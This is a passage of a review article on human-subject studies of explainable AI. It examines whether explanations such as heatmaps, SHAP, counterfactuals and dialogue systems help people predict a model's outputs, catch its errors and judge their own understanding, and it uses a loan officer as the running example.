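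They also prove that an explanation derived from the system can improve a person's predictions of its output even if she knows nothing about the task, provided the output is hidden from her. Their example is an alien who has to sort articles by topic without understanding any human language. The alien could learn from a heatmap highlighting "basketball" that the system files articles containing that string under sport. It could then predict some of the system's outputs without knowing what sport is, but it could not tell when the system had filed an article wrongly.

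An alien like this could pass a forward simulation test, but in a decision task, where people accept or reject the system's outputs, it could do no better than accept them all. The proof assumes that people use all the information in an explanation, so it shows only what is possible, and experiments are needed to measure what people actually gain.

### What Hase and Bansal found

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on two tasks. One model judged whether an extract from a film review was positive or negative, and the other judged from a personal record whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations were:

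- LIME, which shows how much each word or field counted
- Anchor, which gives a rule under which the output will probably stay the same
- a prototype method, which points to a similar known case
- a decision-boundary method, which shows a series of edits that flips the output
- a composite of all four

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took the test twice, with a new task and a new kind of explanation the second time. The researchers collected 2,166 answers in all.

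Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted about 63 per cent of the model's outputs on film reviews and 71 per cent on incomes. Explanations produced only two gains that were clearly above zero. LIME raised accuracy on the income task by 11.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 2 to 20), and the prototype method raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (roughly 1 to 18). No method clearly improved accuracy on film reviews. The composite method, which gave people the most information, added less than half a point on incomes.

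These results are weaker evidence than they may look, both that some explanations help and that others don't. Hase and Bansal report twenty estimates, made by dividing the same answers in two ways, and about one in twenty would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if no explanation had any effect. Each combination of task and explanation also had fewer than four completed tests on average, so the experiment could easily have missed real gains. Hase and Bansal advise caution because the confidence intervals are wide.

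One example shows why an explanation may fail to help with prediction. A review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the model judged it positive. After "bittersweet" was changed to "teary" and two other changes were made, the model judged the review negative. Anchor's explanation of the first output was a rule that applied whenever the review contained the word "bittersweet". That rule may have been accurate, but participants could not use it to predict the output for a review without the word. LIME listed five words, including the three that were changed, but gave them all tiny weights. Participants made 13 predictions about the edited review after seeing one kind of explanation or another, and only 7 were right.

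The edited reviews were often sentences that no critic would write. Hase and Bansal defend using them by saying that the model will produce some output for any input, and that they wanted to assess all its possible behaviour. An operator has less reason to care about inputs she will never encounter, so a gain or loss in prediction accuracy on such sentences is a poor guide to how well she would predict the system in her job.

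Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Higher ratings were not reliably associated with correct predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

The prototype method helped on the counterfactual test but not on the forward one, where accuracy fell slightly. Hase and Bansal suggest that it may help only when people can see the explanation next to the input. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) adds evidence that different explanations work best for different tests. Robust explanations, which stay much the same when the input changes slightly, worked best for counterfactual simulation. For forward simulation, faithful explanations and sparse ones, which mention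 only a few features, did equally well unless time was short, when sparse ones did best. An explanation that helps a loan officer answer an applicant's "what if" question may therefore be unsuitable for making a quick guess about the next file.

### Whether more faithful explanations help more

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 online participants, on heatmaps for image classifiers. They used three sets of images and analysed the answers of about 240 people for each. In each of three rounds, participants trained on five images and then predicted the classifier's output for seven new ones. Some saw heatmaps from one of six methods during training, and some saw none. A control group saw maps of the visually striking parts of each image, which were unrelated to the classifier. If heatmaps helped only by making people pay attention, this group should have improved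 too.

The first classifier was meant to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on whether the background was snow or grass. The researchers showed equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so knowing about dogs didn't help participants predict them. By the third round, people without heatmaps correctly predicted 63 per cent of the outputs, while people who had trained with Grad-CAM, the most useful method on this dataset, predicted 84 per cent.

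The second classifier told apart the leaves of two plant families, which few participants would have known how to do. The best methods again produced significant but smaller gains, because people without heatmaps had already reached 79 per cent by the third round. The third classifier had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, and the researchers again balanced its right and wrong outputs. None of the six methods helped. The irrelevant maps made little difference on any of the three sets, with utilities of 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94, so attention alone does not explain the gains on dogs and leaves.

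Lack of faithfulness does not explain the failure on foxes. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with the erasure test, which deletes the pixels that each heatmap marks as important, and the heatmaps for foxes were no less faithful than the others. On dogs and leaves, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful.

Their explanation is that a heatmap shows where the classifier looked but not what it found there. Snow and grass look so different that knowing the classifier used the background is enough of a clue. But a heatmap that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether the classifier responds to how pointed or how wide they are. Colin and colleagues also found that heatmaps were less useful the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, which supports this explanation. That evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from only three sets of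 images, but the loan officer's heatmap has a similar limit. She can see from the dark red on the debt field that debt counted, but not how much debt is too much.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, point out a weakness in the comparison of methods. Heatmaps from different methods also differ in detail and clutter, so people may do badly with a faithful method because its heatmaps are cluttered. To measure the effect of faithfulness, a researcher has to vary it and keep everything else the same.

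### Varying the faithfulness of a heatmap

Baer and colleagues generated curves that wandered up and down at random for 200 time points. To each curve they added either a peak, for class A, or a valley, for class B, spanning 30 time points at a random place. The curves already had random peaks and valleys of a similar size, so the added one was hard to find by eye. The researchers told participants that an AI was classifying the curves, but no AI existed, and its supposed output was always the true class.

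A heatmap showed which part of the curve the AI had supposedly used, but not whether the shape there was a peak or a valley, so it did not reveal the answer. The researchers randomly assigned 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to four groups. For the first group, the shading lay over the added shape. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it overlapped with the shape. They call this overlap "correctness", and it is a simple form of faithfulness. The heatmaps looked equally convincing in every group.

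Participants predicted how the AI would classify 20 curves and learned its answer after each one. They then predicted 20 more without feedback, with the heatmaps still on screen. Guessing would get half right. Afterwards, participants described in their own words the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Mean simulation accuracy | Participants who named the rule |
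|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower with the 70 and 55 per cent heatmaps than with fully correct ones. The 85 per cent group scored 6.6 points lower than the group with fully correct heatmaps, but the confidence interval runs from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Baer and colleagues treated a difference of 10 points, or two extra mistakes in 20, as the one that mattered. The result therefore neither establishes a drop at 85 per cent nor rules out one of that size. This uncertainty matters because they think differences of about this size are plausible between real explanation methods.

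Reducing the heatmap's correctness from 70 to 55 per cent made almost no further difference. Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of a threshold, somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent, below which more errors in the heatmap stop mattering. But the result may simply reflect how little accuracy was left to lose. The 70 per cent group was already at 54 per cent accuracy, only about 4 points above guessing, so a further fall of 10 points was hardly possible. Ruling out such a fall therefore shows little about how people respond to poor explanations.

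Participants who saw fully correct heatmaps fell into two clusters, one with high scores and one close to guessing, so a mean of .690 describes few of them. Twenty-three of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right. An organisation that looked only at the mean would not know that about half its staff had learned almost nothing. In the 70 and 55 per cent groups, nobody got more than 15 curves right. Poor heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who learned at all.

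Baer and colleagues do not know why so many people failed with a fully correct heatmap. The heatmap showed them where to look, but they still had to notice what the highlighted parts of class A curves had in common. When asked about the AI's pattern, six people in the group given fully correct heatmaps described only the shading. They may not have realised that it marked parts of the curve underneath.

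Of the 23 accurate predictors, only 12 named the rule. Nine described a different pattern and two reported none. Some may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, since an abstract curve is hard to describe. Others may have learned which shapes under the shading went with which answers while believing that the AI used something else. In this group, 12 of the 14 people who named the rule also predicted accurately, so naming the rule was a more reliable sign of accurate prediction than the reverse. That did not hold in the 85 per cent group, where only 8 of the 17 people who named the rule reached the same standard.

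Participants' ratings of the explanations, including how well they felt they understood the AI, were only weakly related to how accurate the participants were. The correlations ranged from .28 to .43 in the group with fully correct heatmaps and were mostly close to zero in the other groups. In the 55 per cent group, where people were barely better than guessing, 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

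Every group in the experiment had a heatmap, so the results show that a misplaced heatmap is worse than a correct one, but not that a correct one is better than none. Comparing .690 with the guessing rate of .5 does not show this either, because people who saw only the curves would also have had 20 rounds of feedback to learn from, and nobody knows how they would have done. For the same reason, the experiment does not show whether the 70 per cent heatmaps were merely useless or drew people's attention away from a shape they might otherwise have found.

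Because the task was invented, participants had no prior knowledge of the curves. Much like Chen and colleagues' alien, they could not score well by solving a task they already knew. But the supposed AI was never wrong, so the task boundary and the model boundary, in Chen and colleagues' terms, were the same. A perfect score would have shown that a participant could learn a rule from heatmaps, but not whether she could learn a faulty rule, as the radiographer had to.

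Baer and colleagues found that faithfulness matters for prediction, while Colin and colleagues found no clear link between the two. These results are compatible because the experiments differed. Colin and colleagues compared real methods, which differed in many ways at once and may not have differed much in faithfulness. Baer and colleagues changed only the position of a single heatmap, moving it far from the correct area. Colin and colleagues also removed the heatmaps before testing (although Baer and colleagues describe them as leaving them in place), so their participants had to remember a rule, while Baer and colleagues' participants only had to use the heatmap in front of them. In both experiments, people could fail to work out what they were looking at even when they knew exactly where to look.

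### Letting people choose their explanations

If a correct heatmap doesn't help half its readers, letting them ask about what they haven't understood might. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) compared a dialogue with a static report as ways to explain a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group saw a report that listed every available explanation of each prediction. The other group clicked on ready-made questions, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one attribute changed, and read the answers in a chat window. Both groups could get the same information.

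Participants first classified ten people by intuition alone. They then studied the model's predictions for ten other cases, and after each one they predicted its output for a slightly altered version. Finally, they predicted the model's output for the original ten people. The dialogue group did better than the report group on these final predictions (*U* = 998, *p* = 0.004). The statistical test compared ranks, so it does not give a difference in percentage points, but the result implies that a random member of the dialogue group would outscore a random member of the report group about 65 per cent of the time. The groups did not differ in how well they felt they understood the model or in confidence.

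The finding is promising but needs repeating. The dialogue group had no significant advantage on the altered cases during training, where one might have expected it first. Mindlin and colleagues also analysed only 107 of the 200 people they recruited. They had added a meaningless attribute, "Work Life Balance", to the records, and they excluded people who cited it as a reason for their final predictions. They meant this as an attention check, but someone who thinks a meaningless attribute drives the model has misunderstood it. Excluding such people could distort a comparison of understanding if one format produced more of them than the other.

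The experiment also does not provide a gain of the kind that Hase and Bansal measured. The first test compared participants' answers with people's true incomes, and the last concerned the model's predictions, so the difference between the scores would mix knowledge of the task with knowledge of the model. Both groups also had explanations, so the result supports one way of presenting them over another but does not show whether either is better than none.

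Within the dialogue group, people who asked more about particular attributes tended to score higher (*r* = .51). Such questions may help, or people who are good at the task may just be more likely to ask them. The highest scorers made most use of the answers about what would happen if one attribute changed. When Mindlin and colleagues asked which explanations had been useful, both the highest and lowest scorers ranked those answers last.

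## What can a person who predicts well still fail to understand?

A loan officer who correctly predicts 95 of her system's next 100 recommendations has done very well on a forward simulation test. She might still be unable to say which of those recommendations were mistakes. She might also be wrong about how the system works, like the accurate predictors in Baer and colleagues' experiment who described a rule that the supposed AI did not use. And during the test she never has to decide whether anyone should get a loan, which is her job.

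### Predicting a system and deciding with its help

Researchers often use prediction as a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the real one. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warned in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that the results may not carry over to the real task. They used the same 24 photographs of meals in two online experiments. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75 per cent of the time.

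In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw each meal, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the fat content for themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no help.

Everyone who saw explanations got photographs of four similar meals for half the questions and a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised for the other half.

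| | Photographs of similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions when the explanation contained an error | 40% | 41% |
| Mean trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| **Deciding with the AI's help** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
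| Mean trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

In the prediction experiment, accuracy was the same with both explanations, but people trusted the AI more when it showed photographs, and 62 per cent preferred that version. A designer who had run only this experiment would probably have chosen the photographs. In the decision experiment, people trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63 per cent preferred that version. However, they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the photographs, a difference that had not appeared in the prediction experiment.

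Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to attention. Predicting an AI from its explanations requires studying them, but a person judging a meal can skip the explanation and accept the advice. Participants in the prediction experiment had found the ingredient lists more demanding than the photographs, so people making decisions may have avoided checking the lists. When the researchers asked 11 more people to think aloud while deciding, which forced them to pay attention, eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction experiment. This result is consistent with the researchers' account, but a sample of 11 people, mostly graduate students, is too small to settle the question.

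The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so the reversal is unlikely to be a fluke. It shows that a prediction test can miss a difference between two explanations that matters once people use them to make decisions. It does not show that good predictors make bad decisions, because these participants predicted poorly and the researchers did not compare the same person's scores on both tasks. Participants knew the true fat content, so they could have scored about 75 per cent by assuming that the AI was always right, but they averaged 64 per cent.

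Explanations improved decisions overall. People were right 46 per cent of the time without help, 68 per cent with recommendations alone and 74 per cent with both recommendations and explanations. However, someone who accepted every recommendation without looking at the meal would have scored 75 per cent. On average, people lost at least as much by rejecting good advice as they gained by catching bad advice.

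### Knowing where a system goes wrong

To catch bad advice, the loan officer needs some idea of where the system makes errors, which Chen and colleagues call *z*. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) measured this separately from two other things people might learn from explanations.

The 42 participants all had experience in jobs that involve making decisions. They worked with a model that estimated bike rentals from the weather, the season and the time of day. The researchers had deliberately trained it on too little data, so it had picked up implausible patterns, such as more rentals in strong winds. Everyone saw the model's estimates and graphs of how each factor affected them. For help with the graphs, one group could question a chatbot and the other could consult a fixed list of questions and answers.

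Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model estimated badly, and got feedback on each. They then gave their own estimates for new cases without feedback or assistance, and answered two sets of eight multiple-choice questions. This produced three scores:

- *Prediction accuracy* was how close their estimates came to the true number of rentals. Despite its name, it is not simulation accuracy, because the target was the truth and not the model's output.
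- *Model understanding* was the share of correct answers about how the model treated each factor, with five options per question.
- *Error identification* was the share of correct answers about where the model went badly wrong, for example in which range of temperatures, with six options per question.

The scores roughly correspond to Chen and colleagues' *f*, *g* and *z*. Participants' estimates (*f*) were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model's. Participants correctly answered about 48 per cent of the questions about the model (*g*), where guessing would give 20 per cent, and about 33 per cent of the questions about its errors (*z*), where guessing would give 17 per cent. A person who knew the answers to about a third of the questions about the model and a fifth of those about its errors, and guessed the rest, would get similar scores.

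Participants therefore improved on the model's estimates while knowing little about where it failed. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have used common sense about cycling in the wind. Common sense would help less with lending.

The chatbot made no significant difference to any of the scores. The group that used it was off by 100.7 rentals on average, compared with 97.9 for the group with the fixed list. The chatbot group scored 50 per cent on model understanding and 34 per cent on error identification, compared with 47 and 31 per cent for the other group. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change this, but their data don't support such a firm view. The test statistic they report implies that the chatbot group's average error could plausibly have been from about 10 rentals smaller to about 15 larger than the other group's. A difference of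 10 or 15 would matter, because the participants' whole advantage over the model was 21 rentals.

The researchers call the results preliminary. Every participant had the graphs and some form of help, so the results don't show how people would have done with feedback alone. The planned full study will include a group without assistance.

### Noticing that a capability is missing

Many of a system's errors may come from one missing capability, as when the radiographer's tool mistakes surgical clips for tumours. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations help people find such a missing capability.

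The researchers used AI systems that answer a question about a picture and add a sentence of explanation. For half the items, they gave the system a greyscale copy of the picture. Participants always saw the picture in colour and did not know about the switch. The researchers kept only items that the system answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale, so that the loss of colour accounted for the error.

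Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the explanations. After each item, both groups rated from 1 to 5 how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall. If the explanations had exposed the defect, people who saw them should have rated the system's ability to recognise colours no higher than people who saw only the answers.

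Instead, they rated everything higher, including colour. For wrong answers based on greyscale pictures, the average colour rating was 1.7 to 1.8 without explanations and 1.9 to 2.4 with them, depending on the system and the set of pictures. Ratings of overall competence rose from between 1.6 and 1.9 to between 1.9 and 2.2. People still thought poorly of the systems, so the "illusion" in the title was mild, but the explanations had moved their opinion in the wrong direction.

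Participants did have some suspicion about colour, which they tended to rate a little below the other abilities. They did so even without explanations, and Sieker and colleagues found only weak evidence that explanations helped. The effect may have depended on the pictures, since on average explanations widened the gap between colour and the other abilities for artificial scenes of coloured objects but not for ordinary photographs.

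The wording of the explanations suggests why they helped so little. Given a greyscale photograph, one system answered that the season was autumn because the trees were green and the grass was dry. It had no information about colour, but language models can produce a likely colour word from context, and trees are usually green. These plausible but unfaithful explanations hid the defect, which users might have noticed if the explanations had contained no colour words or absurd ones.

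The study's design made the defect harder to find than it might be at work. Participants saw answers from several systems in mixed order, some based on colour pictures and some on greyscale ones, so they could not learn what mistakes a single faulty system tended to make. An operator who used one for weeks might notice that its mistakes were mostly about colour. Sieker and colleagues also asked participants to rate each ability but never asked them what was wrong with the system, which would have tested diagnosis more directly.

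### Reading too much into an explanation

A faithful explanation can also mislead a person who uses it to answer a question it doesn't cover. The loan officer sees that debt is dark red on one applicant's heatmap and concludes that debt matters most for every applicant. She has read the heatmap correctly, but it explains only the decision about that applicant.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, measured how often people make unsupported inferences of this kind. The researchers showed 200 people four explanations of models that predicted the risk of a disease. They chose models simple enough to guarantee that the explanations were accurate. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one of the two could be judged true or false from the explanation.

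One explanation, for example, was a bar chart of how much the model relied on each health measure overall. It was paired with the statement that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk. The chart shows how much each measure matters but not in which direction, so the correct answer was "cannot infer", even though the statement may well be true of the model.

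When the explanation settled whether a statement was true, 85 per cent of people judged it correctly from a diagram of how the prediction changed with two of the measures, 68 per cent from the bar chart, 53 per cent from a counterfactual explanation and 50 per cent from the full structure of the model. When the explanation left the statement open, people did best with the counterfactual explanation, but only 39 per cent were right, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three answers. "Cannot infer" was the correct answer to half of all the questions, but participants chose it less than a quarter of the time.

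Xuan and colleagues conclude that people read more into explanations that are easier to understand. Their evidence is mixed. People did over-read the two easiest explanations more than the counterfactual one. But the full structure of the model was the hardest explanation to understand, and people were not reliably better at recognising its limits than those of the two easiest. The general finding that people miss what an explanation leaves out is much better supported.

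Interviews in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) show how people come to make such inferences. Nine people with no training in machine learning saw three explanations of the score a model gave one applicant for a higher credit card limit. They saw the explanations one at a time and answered the same four questions about each. No single explanation contained enough information to answer all four.

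The participants rarely said that an explanation didn't contain the answer. A feature importance chart, for example, showed how much each of the applicant's details had raised or lowered his score. Four people took a negative bar to mean that he should increase that value. But a negative bar for having four credit cards doesn't show that the model would score him higher with six, or even with two. The counterfactual explanation gave the smallest set of changes that would lead to a better score, and seven people assumed that the details it listed had mattered most to the original score.

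The third explanation was a set of curves, each showing how this applicant's score would change if one detail varied and the others stayed fixed. All nine participants judged a detail's importance from the shape of its curve and assumed that the curves would hold for other applicants. The researchers call such explanations "leaky" because people can't tell what they may conclude from them without knowing how the method works, which the display hides.

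Showing people all three explanations together didn't reliably correct their misunderstandings. One participant had used the curves to rank the applicant's details by importance, which the curves can't show. The feature importance chart does show this, and its ranking seemed to match, so the participant took it as proof that the curves could be read that way. Others ignored whichever explanation didn't fit what they already believed.

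### Expecting the system to decide as one would oneself

People may also fill the gaps in an explanation with their own way of deciding. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that a person starts out expecting an AI to label a picture as she would. Given a saliency map, which is a heatmap laid over the picture, she compares it with the map that she would draw to justify each possible label. The theory combines the two steps using Bayes' rule:

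P(*c* | *e*, *x*) ∝ P(*c* | *x*) × *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*)

Here *x* is the picture, *c* is a label and *e* is the map. The first term on the right is her estimate, before seeing the map, of how likely the AI was to choose that label. The second grows as the AI's map becomes more similar to the one she would draw for that label.

Suppose she sees a picture of a toaster and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the AI labelled it "toaster" and a 30 per cent chance that it chose "quill". The map then highlights a long thin shape, which she thinks is five times as likely if the AI chose "quill" as if it chose "toaster". The weights become 0.7 × 1 for "toaster" and 0.3 × 5 for "quill", so she now puts the chance that the AI chose "quill" at 1.5/2.2, or 68 per cent.

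To test the theory, the researchers asked people which of two labels an AI had given to each of 89 pictures. The AI had been right on only 30 of them, but people who saw no maps expected it to choose the true label 73 per cent of the time, presumably because the pictures were easy for them. Compared with that group, people who saw the maps were about 14 percentage points better at predicting the AI's label when it was wrong, and slightly worse when it was right. The maps made predictions worse on 33 of the 89 pictures.

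The theory used maps that other participants had drawn to predict how often people would be right about each picture, with a correlation of .86. That figure may overstate the theory's precision, because its starting beliefs came from the answers of people who saw the same pictures without maps. Still, the theory predicted responses significantly better with the comparison of maps than without it.

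If the theory is right, a heatmap helps people notice an error mainly when the AI has used a part of the picture that they would not have used. When the AI uses the part they expect but misjudges it, the heatmap matches the one they would have drawn, so they have no reason to doubt the answer. A loan officer who thinks debt should matter most would be reassured by dark red on the debt field, even if the system had treated a small debt as a large one. She might also reject a sound recommendation because its heatmap looked strange to her. However, Yang and colleagues tested only images, and an officer with years of experience of one system may no longer expect it to reach decisions the way she does.

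### Teaching people what an explanation leaves out

The interviews led Xuan and colleagues to build a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that corrects the misreading before answering the question. When a user asks about the model, the chatbot checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the question. If not, it tells the user why and then shows an explanation that can. For example, if a person looking at a curve asked which detail mattered most, the chatbot would say that the curve shows only what happens when one detail changes, and would then show a feature importance chart.

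In September 2026, the researchers reported a test of the chatbot with 316 people, who saw explanations in the form of either feature importance charts or curves. A control group got the explanation with a short note on what it showed. A second group could also question a limited version of the chatbot, which pointed out what the explanation could not answer but offered no alternative. A third group used the full version. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot, and for six of these the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

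With feature importance charts, the control group recognised 28.7 per cent of the unanswerable questions. The limited chatbot raised this to 49.7 per cent and the full one to 65.7 per cent. With curves, the corresponding figures were 16.4, 34.3 and 60.6 per cent.

These gains are large, and they didn't come simply from people answering "cannot tell" more often. Doing so would have lowered their scores on the answerable questions, but those scores rose by about 13 points with the full chatbot for both types of explanation. Extra time may explain some of the gain over the control group, because people with a chatbot spent five or six minutes longer on the study. But the full and limited versions took about the same time, so extra time can't explain the difference between them.

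No group used an ordinary chatbot that showed a suitable explanation without first correcting the misreading, so the alternative explanations alone may account for much of the benefit. The researchers left this group out because such a chatbot had not reliably helped in the interviews, but those included only nine people. Shortly after using the full version, people still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The study also tested only whether people understood the explanation, not whether they became better at predicting the model or making decisions with it.

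### A test item for each ability

The items below are for the loan officer. The examiner can get the right answers to some from the system alone, but others require past loans whose outcomes the bank already knows.

| Ability | Test item | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | "What will the system recommend for this new applicant?" | The system's actual recommendation |
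| Knowing how the system uses a field | "If this applicant's income rose from £20,000 to £40,000 and nothing else changed, would her risk score rise, fall or stay the same?" | Running the system on the altered application |
| Recognising errors | "For which of these six income bands are the system's recommendations least reliable?" | Past loans, compared with what the system recommended |
| Diagnosing a missing capability | "All ten of these recommendations are wrong for the same reason. Which field is the system failing to read?" | The examiner, who blanked out the field on purpose |
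| Knowing what an explanation leaves out | "Debt is dark red on this applicant's heatmap. Does debt matter most for all applicants: yes, no, or cannot tell from this heatmap?" | The way the heatmap works: it covers one decision, so "cannot tell" |
| Deciding with the system's help | "Here are an application, the system's recommendation and its heatmap. Would you approve the loan?" | Past loans, with separate scores for cases where the system was right and where it was wrong |

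## Can people tell whether they understand an AI system?

Instead of writing and marking test items like these, a bank could ask the loan officer how well she understands the system. Her answer would measure her felt understanding. It would be evidence of a working understanding only if people who feel they understand a system are usually better at predicting it. Psychologists had reasons to doubt this link before anyone studied it with AI.

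### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday objects such as zips and can openers. A later paper on the subject, *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describes the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items.
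3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

The second ratings were lower. People had thought they knew how a zip works until they had to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) reports that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately.

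Researchers have proposed several causes. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. They can name an object's parts and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. They don't know what a complete explanation would look like, so they can't tell how much their own leaves out, and they rarely practise giving one. All of these could affect the loan officer. She has seen hundreds of heatmaps and can name every field on the form, but nobody has asked her to explain how the system combines them.

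She may also answer a different question from the one her manager asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone. People may also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. An officer who says she understands the system may mean only that she can use the screen.

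A fall in someone's rating is also hard to interpret. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. The officer might therefore lower her rating because explaining the system has made her more modest in general, not because she has noticed a particular gap in her knowledge.

The original experiments don't show whether operators misjudge their working understanding. An operator may be able to predict a system without knowing its mechanism, and people accurately judge some kinds of their own practical knowledge. To find out, researchers had to ask people how well they understood an AI system and then test them.

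### The illusion in a lending tool

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, used a lending task. Participants played private lenders on a website where individuals request loans. An AI system used seven fields of each application to estimate the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The system was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

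The explanations came from SHAP, a widely used method that takes the difference between an applicant's estimated risk and the average risk and divides it among the fields. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a table like a spreadsheet. Values that raised the estimate were in red cells, and values that lowered it were in blue cells. For example, the average risk was 32 per cent, and having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's estimate by 7 percentage points. Participants could also load new requests or invent an applicant and see the result.

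The researchers ran the study twice, once with 40 people supervised by a moderator over video call and once with 107 people who worked alone online. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. A 1 meant they could name the fields the system used, a 4 meant they knew which fields mattered more, and a 7 meant they knew how much particular values mattered and how the fields interacted.

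| Stage just completed | Mean rating, moderated group | Mean rating, online group |
|---|---|---|
| Studying predictions without explanations | (stage omitted) | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of how the system works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants predicted the risk the system would give an applicant, choosing from five bands such as 0 to 20 per cent. In the other two, they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Both groups had learned something, but much less than their ratings of their own understanding suggested. In the moderated group, 63 per cent lowered their ratings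 between exploring the explanations and seeing their results, as did 72 per cent of the online group.

The online group rated their understanding lower at the end than before they saw any explanations. They first rated it 4.33, after looking at a table of predictions for a few minutes. Explanations raised the rating by about 0.4 points, and the test results then lowered it by a full point.

In the original experiments, having to explain a system exposed the illusion, but here it did so only in the moderated group. Nearly half of that group lowered their ratings after writing their explanations, compared with a quarter of the online group, whose average hardly changed. Chromik and colleagues attribute the difference to effort. The moderated group spent about 11 minutes writing and the online group about 7. Taking the test did not lower either group's average rating. Both groups stayed confident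 until they saw their scores, so an operator who never hears her test result may learn nothing about her own limits.

Six participants thought aloud as they worked, which helps show how the false confidence arose. They all noticed that fields interacted, but they often misjudged how much the interactions mattered. Some remembered odd cases as general rules, for example that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk. They missed that another field, such as gender, had also affected the estimate.

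The study shows that people overrated their understanding, but not that the explanations were the main cause. No group took the test without seeing explanations, and the online group's first ratings were already high. People predictably lowered their ratings after learning that they got three questions out of eight right, but the important finding is that they had expected to do better.

### What the questionnaires ask

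Chromik and colleagues used a single rating with carefully explained levels. Researchers often use questionnaires with several items instead, and average the answers.

Hoffman and colleagues published the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in 2018. People use it to rate whether an explanation is satisfying, detailed enough and complete. Its designers checked that experts thought its questions belonged in a measure of satisfaction, but a person may be satisfied with an explanation and learn nothing from it.

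The subjective information processing awareness (SIPA) scale, by Schrills and colleagues (2022), measures something closer to felt understanding. It has two questions each on how transparent, how understandable and how predictable the system seems.

The newest scale focuses on the last of these. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) defines its subject as the degree to which a user feels able to predict how a system behaves. Users rate their agreement with six items from 1 to 7, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" and "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior."

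The items reflect two reasons someone might fail to predict a system. They may have seen too few of its outputs, which more experience would fix. Or the system may be partly random, and then experience can't fully help. Two items cover each reason, and two cover predictability overall. One item, on whether the person can tell the reasons for the system's decisions, fits less well. The underwriter who predicts the loan system at a glance but can't state its rule might agree with the other five items and disagree with this one.

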